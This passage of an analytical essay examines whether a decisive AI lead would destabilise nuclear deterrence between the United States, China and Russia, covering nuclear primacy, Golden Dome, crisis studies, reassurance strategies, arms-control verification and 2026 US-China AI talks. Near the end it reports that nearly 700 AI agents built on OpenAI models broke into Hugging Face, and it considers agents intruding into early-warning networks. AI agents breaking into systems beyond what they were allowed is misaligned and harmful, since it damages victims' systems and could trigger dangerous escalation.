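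Four years later Lieber and Press claimed that the United States had achieved nuclear primacy or was close to it. They modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and found that it had a good chance of destroying every long-range Russian weapon. Russia had 58 per cent fewer land-based intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had at the end of the Cold War. In the debate that followed, Lieber and Press acknowledged that fear of an American first strike might lead a rival to do something rash. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) notes that by 2020 the two were arguing that keeping a nuclear advantage served American interests.

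If the United States did have nuclear primacy, it gained little visible benefit from it. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The United States did not fight for either country, and President Biden cited the danger of direct war with Russia as a reason to stay out of the fighting in Ukraine. Russian leaders may have doubted that an American president would trust a calculation that assumed a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia also began building better mobile missiles and submarines.

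In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, which he said were a response to American missile defence. They included Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo, which avoids missile interceptors by travelling underwater, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly around American defences. In *Red Glare*, Long (2018) asks why Russia wanted these weapons when it already had more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads and reliable missiles to carry them. He attributes their appeal partly to Russia's experience of the Second World War, which began for the Soviet Union with a German surprise attack.

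The United States had only a few dozen interceptors defending its territory in 2018, so Russia was preparing for defences the United States might build later. Russia responded by building weapons instead of attacking, which is reassuring in one respect. But an explosion in August 2019, which American officials linked to Burevestnik, killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists. Russia announced successful tests of both Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. Partly because the United States tried to defend itself against North Korea, it now faces weapons that its missile defences were not designed to stop.

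### Golden Dome and China's build-up

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had said their defences at home were meant for small attacks and that they relied on retaliation to deter Russia and China. Trump's order also covered attacks from Russia and China. In May he put the cost at $175 billion, though independent estimates for more ambitious versions were far higher.

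China and Russia responded that May with a joint statement calling the Golden Dome plan deeply destabilising. They objected that it would separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, which arms treaties had long treated together. China's foreign ministry also warned that it could turn space into a battlefield. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Preble and Ruiz argue that Golden Dome, together with a $1.7 trillion programme to modernise American nuclear forces and the neglect of arms control, is consistent with a bid to dominate every stage of a nuclear conflict.

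China was already enlarging its arsenal when Trump gave his order. The Pentagon estimated that it had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and in December 2025 still expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images. China is also developing early-warning systems that could let it launch its missiles before an enemy's warheads arrive.

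China's nuclear build-up began years before Golden Dome, so Golden Dome can't have caused it. Earlier American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons may have, but China may also want to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan or to have an arsenal fit for a great power. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, since each would lead China to build roughly the same forces. China has the production lines to respond further if Golden Dome progresses. Its growing arsenal has in turn become an argument for more American weapons. A bipartisan congressional commission, quoted by Preble and Ruiz, concluded in 2023 that the United States needed a larger or different nuclear force to face both Russia and China.

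### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

How much a rival should fear a partial escape from mutual vulnerability depends on what the leader could do with it. Falling behind could mean a long series of forced concessions if nuclear superiority lets a country win confrontations without fighting. If superiority gives little leverage, a rival can fall further behind without losing much, as long as some of its weapons would survive an attack.

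The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority helps because the country that expects less damage from a nuclear war can run a higher risk of one. In a 2013 article he examined 20 crises between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001. He looked at each of the 26 pairs of opponents once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. The side with more nuclear weapons achieved its aims in 14 of the 26 pairs (54 per cent), and the side with fewer did so in four (15 per cent).

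If each of those 18 successes came from a separate, independent contest with a single winner, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. But several pairs came from the same crisis, so the evidence is weaker than that. The United States was often the superior side, and it also had the world's largest economy and navy. With so few crises, no statistical method can separate the effect of warheads from these other advantages well.

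Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in the same issue. They studied more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Nuclear states got what they wanted about one time in five, and non-nuclear states about one time in three. They concluded that nuclear weapons are good at deterring attacks but poor at forcing an opponent to give something up, because a threat to use them over a limited demand is hard to believe.

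The two studies measure different things. Kroenig compared nuclear powers with each other, while most of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases involved at least one country without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann also counted only explicit threats. A very powerful state may get its way without making one, and may have to threaten only its most stubborn opponents, so the success rate of its threats would understate its power. Kroenig's crises have a similar problem, because a weaker country may start a crisis only when it cares deeply about the outcome.

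Preble and Ruiz reject statistical comparisons of crises because, they think, these treat crises as interchangeable when individual leaders' fears and mistakes decided them. They examined four examples that supporters of nuclear superiority often cite, including the Cuban missile crisis, and found that the leaders involved experienced superiority as either irrelevant or a source of dangerous pressure. In 1962 the United States had, by McNamara's later count, about 5,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, but counting the outcome simply as an American victory omits Kennedy's secret agreement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, which gave Khrushchev another reason to retreat.

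Given this record, it seems unlikely that a somewhat better arsenal would let the United States dictate terms to China. The record is much weaker evidence about a leading country that could disarm its rival almost completely, because no country in these samples had that ability against a large nuclear power after the 1960s. Kroenig's argument could also matter even if it is wrong, because Chinese officials who found it persuasive would have more reason to resist an American lead early.

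### When countries attacked

In a 2010 article, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compared pairs of countries between 1941 and 2000 to study when governments attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered doing so. Governments were more likely to do either if the two countries had fought before or had very different foreign policies, or if the country seeking nuclear weapons was highly autocratic. These findings suggest that governments respond to who is building a weapon as well as to the weapon itself.

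These findings have mixed implications for AI. China and the United States fought in Korea and have very different foreign policies, which would raise the risk of an attack. If the United States were behind, China's autocratic government would raise it further, so an American attack on Chinese AI might be more likely than the reverse. But AI data centres are not weapons plants, and nearly all the recorded attacks hit countries without nuclear weapons. An exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor even though Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. Iraq was already under heavy bombing, which is consistent with the view that such attacks are more likely once a war has begun.

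Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson found in a 2015 article that war becomes more likely when one side can expect a large shift in power. Earlier researchers had often measured how power actually changed. That method misses shifts that war prevented, as when a declining state attacks and wins. Bell and Johnson instead estimated the shifts that governments could have expected beforehand. Their result supports the general theory of preventive war, but it comes mostly from countries that could not destroy each other with nuclear weapons.

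These two studies are fairly consistent with the nuclear cases. Governments that fear a shift in power are more tempted to use force, and they have sometimes used it against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. When the rival had nuclear weapons, they mostly built more weapons instead. The main reason for the difference is probably the damage a nuclear war would do, as the theory predicts. But the nuclear powers also had time to build more weapons, and an AI race might not leave them enough time to respond that way.

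### How much the past can show

The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis, and that American fears of nuclear weapons have grown out of proportion to the danger.

The absence of nuclear war can't show that attempts to escape mutual vulnerability are safe. There are about five completed episodes in which a nuclear power threatened to gain a decisive advantage over a rival or to stop one from catching up: the American monopoly, the plans against China, the Soviet threats of 1969, SDI, and American primacy after the ABM Treaty. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all five without one would still have been about one in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). However, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that such attempts usually lead to war.

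Some of the people who lived through these years thought luck had played a part. Preble and Ruiz write that at least one crisis would have led to nuclear war but for one person's judgement, through a mechanism no head of state controlled. In 1962 the commander of a Soviet submarine, harassed by American ships near Cuba, reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, is credited with dissuading him. Arkhipov and Petrov may instead show how reluctant people are to start a nuclear war. Both explanations are plausible, but if human reluctance has been so important in preventing nuclear war, a country should be wary of handing such decisions to automated systems.

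Historians also warn against drawing rules from so few events. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, writes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want lessons. The five episodes also don't all test the same argument. In 1964 the strongest country considered attacking a weaker one that had no bomb, while in the 1980s a country with thousands of warheads worried that its rival might build a missile defense. Neither is quite the case of a nuclear power losing its deterrent.

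The biggest difference between these cases and a large AI lead is speed. Reagan announced SDI in 1983, and the United States abandoned it ten years later without building a shield. Putin presented Poseidon sixteen years after the ABM Treaty ended. Pimpale estimates that a leader in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival, which would leave much less time.

In most of these episodes the threatened country protected itself by building weapons, which takes years. A government with only months would have to rely on quicker, riskier precautions, such as launching on warning.

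## What a leader could do to make its lead less threatening

A rival that puts its missiles on launch-on-warning because it fears an American lead also endangers Americans. The United States would therefore have its own reasons to reassure the rival. The last premise of the case against racing is that the United States can't do this, because a promise not to use a future advantage offers little assurance once the advantage exists.

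Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, groups the ways to avert a preventive attack on AI into three strategies. A country can make an attack unlikely to succeed ("protect and preempt"), make the consequences too severe for the attacker ("threaten and respond"), or make peace more attractive ("reassure and reward"). Only reassurance directly addresses the rival's fear, and the other two can make that fear worse.

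### Protecting the programme

The leader could hide its data centres, harden them, defend them against missiles, or build spares, some in allied countries. Mueller notes that most of the costs come up front and that the work may slow the research it protects. Partial protection may achieve little. If an attacker can choose among ten targets, each offering a 30 per cent chance of crippling the programme, the attacker still has a 30 per cent chance when nine of them are perfectly protected.

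Protection is also a poor deterrent when an attacker has little to lose by trying. Suppose China would gain 50 units of value from crippling the American programme. If it would lose 10 units by launching a missile strike, whether or not the strike succeeded, the strike would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 20 per cent. A cyberattack that would lose it 0.1 units would be worth trying at any chance above 0.2 per cent.

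The "preempt" part of the strategy means attacking the rival's hackers, missiles or AI before the rival can use them. Such an attack could start the war it was meant to prevent, and would confirm the rival's fears.

Hardening and secrecy can help a country escape mutually assured destruction as well as prevent theft. A rival should infer less from each precaution the more common it is among governments that aren't trying to escape mutual destruction.

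Suppose China thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States is planning an escape. If 90 per cent of governments with such a plan would fortify their data centres, and 60 per cent of governments without one would too, seeing the fortifications should raise China's estimate only to about 27 per cent. But if 90 per cent of governments with a plan would hide their best research from outsiders, and only 20 per cent of those without one would, seeing that secrecy instead should raise the estimate from 20 per cent to about 53 per cent.

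Mueller thinks most measures that protect AI give a country little extra offensive power, so spare data centres should be less alarming than hidden ones. Spare centres would still take away the rival's option of sabotage, and the rival might attack before the centres were finished. Building them early, before anyone expects a decisive lead, would reduce that danger.

### Threatening to retaliate

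The United States already pays for armed forces that can hurt China, so a threat to retaliate would add little to its costs. The threat should deter a large attack much better than a small or deniable one.

Retaliating only against the attacker's AI might not deter an attack. Mueller suggests that a country losing the race could welcome such an exchange, since it would give up a weaker AI to destroy a stronger one. The United States would have to threaten something worse, which would be less credible. Getting better at identifying the attacker might help more than making a bigger threat. If retaliation would do 40 units of harm to China and the United States had a one-in-four chance of identifying it as the attacker, the expected punishment would be 10. Raising that chance to three in four would raise the expected punishment to 30.

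A government can also make its threats more believable by putting valuable targets near cities, where an attack would kill civilians and make escalation more likely. This would endanger the people living there, and it is the opposite of what MAIM's supporters want.

The threat of retaliation does not improve what a rival expects from peace. Mueller's example is Japan, whose leaders were desperate enough in 1941 to start a disastrous war. The United States could also use its retaliatory forces to attack first, so strengthening them might make a rival more desperate.

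### Making peace more attractive

Mueller's options for reassuring China include joint AI development, exchanges between American and Chinese companies, more openness about American plans, and deliberately leaving American AI exposed to attack. An international project that excluded China might still reassure Beijing a little if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain Washington.

He doubts that reassurance will work well between the United States and China soon. Reputations change slowly, and foreign officials can nearly always find some action that fits their existing suspicions. When a government's actions don't match its words, those officials believe the actions. Rewards work best if they last only as long as the other side behaves well.

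The strategies also conflict with each other. A country can't make its data centres both very safe and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may make the rival less hostile while increasing its power to attack. Mueller would begin with the measures that conflict least: more resilient infrastructure, better ways to identify attackers, talks with China, and less boasting about what AGI could do in war.

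### When a rival could believe in restraint

A promise is easier to trust if the other side would have time to respond to a breach. Let $t_b$ be the time the leader would need to build the forbidden capability, $t_d$ the time before the rival noticed, and $t_r$ the time the rival would need to protect itself. The rival is reasonably safe as long as

$$t_b > t_d + t_r.$$

Suppose the United States would need 36 months to build a missile shield, and China would notice after six months and need another 24 to add decoys to its missiles. China would have six months to spare. If AI cut the shield's construction time to 18 months, the shield would be ready a year before the decoys. An AI lead can therefore weaken an agreement even when both sides comply with it.

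Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, similarly think countries could cooperate on AI agreements only if nobody could keep an advantage secret for long and the gains from cheating were limited.

### Leaving the rival's deterrent intact

If China built more mobile launchers or sent more submarines to sea, the United States could choose not to respond with more weapons designed to destroy them. A promise not to threaten China's second strike would be simpler, but China could not check it, because the United States could change its war plans quickly and in secret. With stronger forces that it could check itself, China would depend on its own precautions for its safety instead of on American goodwill. Fearon also sees stronger second-strike forces as the main remedy for fears of a first strike.

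This would leave Americans still exposed to Chinese missiles, but they would keep many of the benefits of a lead. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib expect that if deterrence survives, a country with AGI will become much better at winning proxy wars, while its nuclear rivals will lose influence abroad but still be able to defend their own territory. Keeping its deterrent would therefore only partly reassure China, which could still lose a conflict over Taiwan.

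Goldstein and Salib also describe what a nuclear power might do without such reassurance. It might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the order. It might even hide a huge stockpile on its own territory and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting it off. Missile defences couldn't stop this because the bombs would explode where they were stored. All of these measures would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, so the leader has a strong interest in letting its rival protect itself in safer ways.

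### Limiting missile defences and submarine tracking

Pimpale considers a treaty that would cap satellites, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Thousands of interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide and slow to build, so a cap on them does fairly well on the timing test. Radar satellites are harder to limit because the ones that could follow missile trucks have many other uses. Software for tracking submarines is even harder to limit because the United States could improve it without China noticing.

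A ban on American underwater drones in agreed waters near China would be easier to enforce, since the Chinese navy could look for them. It would not stop satellites from searching the same waters.

A treaty also has to last. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia had years to prepare new weapons. If technology moves much faster, a rival might have only the treaty's notice period to prepare.

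Pimpale himself objects that the leader has no reason to sign a treaty from which only the other side gains. In his view, arms control has worked only when the burdens were symmetrical. One answer is that the leader gains too, because it avoids an attack. Suppose escaping from mutual vulnerability would be worth 100 to the United States, an attempt would have a 30 per cent chance of success, and a war would mean a loss of 500. If the attempt leads to war with probability $w$, the attempt is worth $30 - 500w$ on average. A treaty that prevents both the attempt and the war is better once $w$ is above 6 per cent. If success is as unlikely as Fearon thinks, say 3 per cent, the treaty is better once $w$ is above 0.6 per cent.

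This answer will not persuade an American president who expects China to give in. A better argument may be that a country seven months ahead can't be sure of staying ahead, and the same treaty would protect it if it fell behind. The best time to negotiate is therefore probably before the lead becomes large, although the rival may not yet see the need.

Recent nuclear diplomacy has not come close to such limits. Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration contained no cuts, inspections or timetable, according to AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits of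 its own. China has about 620 warheads, while each of the others has more than 5,000. China might be more interested in limits on missile defence than in limits on warheads, given its objections to Golden Dome.

### Inspecting large computing sites

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutron emissions to distinguish the forbidden SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no equivalent. Inspectors might count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use, but experts have not agreed on a test that would show what harm a model could do.

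Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost the same and are mixed together throughout the economy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's army, but one who examined an AI model closely enough to rule out military uses might learn its algorithms, its training data and how the government planned to use it. The United States would probably refuse such an inspection, and China would have little reason to trust a less thorough one.

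The leader could also expel the inspectors and keep every model it had already trained. But the expulsion would be public, and would warn the rival much more clearly than benchmark scores or rumours could. Inspections might therefore be more useful for alerting the rival than for restraining the leader. Even as a warning, they would work only if the leader couldn't do the same research at small, secret sites.

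Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for AI arms control. They suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without imposing limits.

### Sharing the benefits

A leader could offer its rival new medicines, access to its AI models, or a share of the profits. If the United States led, China could easily check what it received, but not what the United States was keeping back. The United States could also stop sharing once it no longer feared an attack.

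A gift to a rival is more reassuring if the leader can't easily take it back. If Chinese companies use an American model over the internet, the United States can cut them off in a day. If they have a copy of the model, the United States can't cut them off, but it also no longer has a lead in that model. The most reassuring gifts are therefore the ones that shrink the lead most.

American policy is mostly moving the other way. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share the country's technological lead. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the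 most advanced. That would give China better technology while preserving the American lead.

### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe think governments should stop trying to limit AI itself and instead make its military uses recognisable. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military systems to carry a cryptographic mark, run on separate hardware or networks, and make decisions that people can understand. Auditors would check the systems. Other countries would have to accept the rules to buy military AI from members.

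Rockets are a precedent for making weapons easier to distinguish from similar technology. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos, while space launchers stayed above ground. Governments had made these decisions for other reasons, but as a result outsiders could easily tell the two apart.

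Companies might join out of self-interest. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose as much as $600 million a year if member countries closed their markets to them. Governments are also large customers for AI and could choose to buy only from companies that followed the rules.

An auditor could confirm that a particular drone carried the mark, but not that the United States had no unmarked ones. Software that analyses data from ocean sensors might not count as a weapon at all. If the rules applied from the start, removing the marks later would be expensive and might drive away a company's customers, which gives the leader some reason not to cheat. But Vaynman and Volpe admit that the cartel is feasible only if being first to AGI does not let a country eliminate its adversaries. The cartel could reduce suspicion about drones and robotic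 ships, but would probably fail if the rival feared a decisive lead.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American officials have found it difficult to discuss AI dangers with China. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the discussion to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw American proposals for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in both capitals in 2026, after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model.

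On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators could make American companies more careful, but they would reassure China only if it trusted them and learned what they found. Slowing the industry would do more to reduce China's fear of a sudden breakthrough, but it would also help China catch up if Chinese companies did not slow down.

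Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely use would be to report an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such agents got into a Chinese early-warning network, Beijing might think a nuclear attack was coming, and a quick explanation could be very valuable. But a real attacker would also call the intrusion an accident, so the message would help only if China had some way to check it.

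Triolo added that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. By mid-November neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, which was more general, Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

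A rule like this could reduce the risk of two automated systems escalating before anyone can stop them. It would do much less to reduce the threat from an AI lead, because a president could personally approve a disarming strike that AI had made possible. Neither side has said how it would check that the other was keeping the agreement. Bessent also said that American companies had to stay ahead of China, and that the competition would not affect the agreement.

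These understandings depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. CNA reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge. But Trump's party had just lost control of both houses of Congress, and China has to consider what a later president would do with the lead. The two leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" and were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

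### Restraint, speed or giving up the lead

A leader that distrusts all these arrangements could try to finish before its rival reacts. This would work only if the rival notices too late, can do little, or prefers giving in to fighting, and only if the leader can finish, which Fearon doubts. If the leader tried and failed, its later promises of restraint would be harder to believe.

Speed is attractive because it might shorten the period of danger. A two-year sprint with a 10 per cent risk of war each year has a total risk of 19 per cent. Ten years of restraint at 2 per cent a year has almost the same total risk, about 18 per cent. Restraint therefore has to make each year much safer, and to keep doing so as new models revive the rival's fears. But this comparison understates the risk of sprinting, because it counts none after the second year.

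The leader could also give up its lead by slowing down until its rival caught up. The rival would no longer have reason to attack out of fear of falling behind, but this assumes that it would not then race ahead. If China did race ahead, Americans would have to rely on its promise of restraint, and some would start to consider a preventive attack. Giving up the lead would be less dangerous if a country that comes second can still defend itself with nuclear weapons, as Fearon believes. The United States would also find it difficult to prove that it had slowed down, because if American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese officials might suspect that the companies were keeping such models secret.

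Restraint works best with a rival that mainly wants to keep its deterrent safe. A rival that wanted to dominate its region could accept assurances and use the time to catch up. If Chinese leaders mainly feared losing power at home, the United States would have to convince them that it was not trying to overthrow them. Russia has little hope of catching up in AI, so limits on American missile defences and submarine tracking would probably reassure it more than any agreement about AI models.
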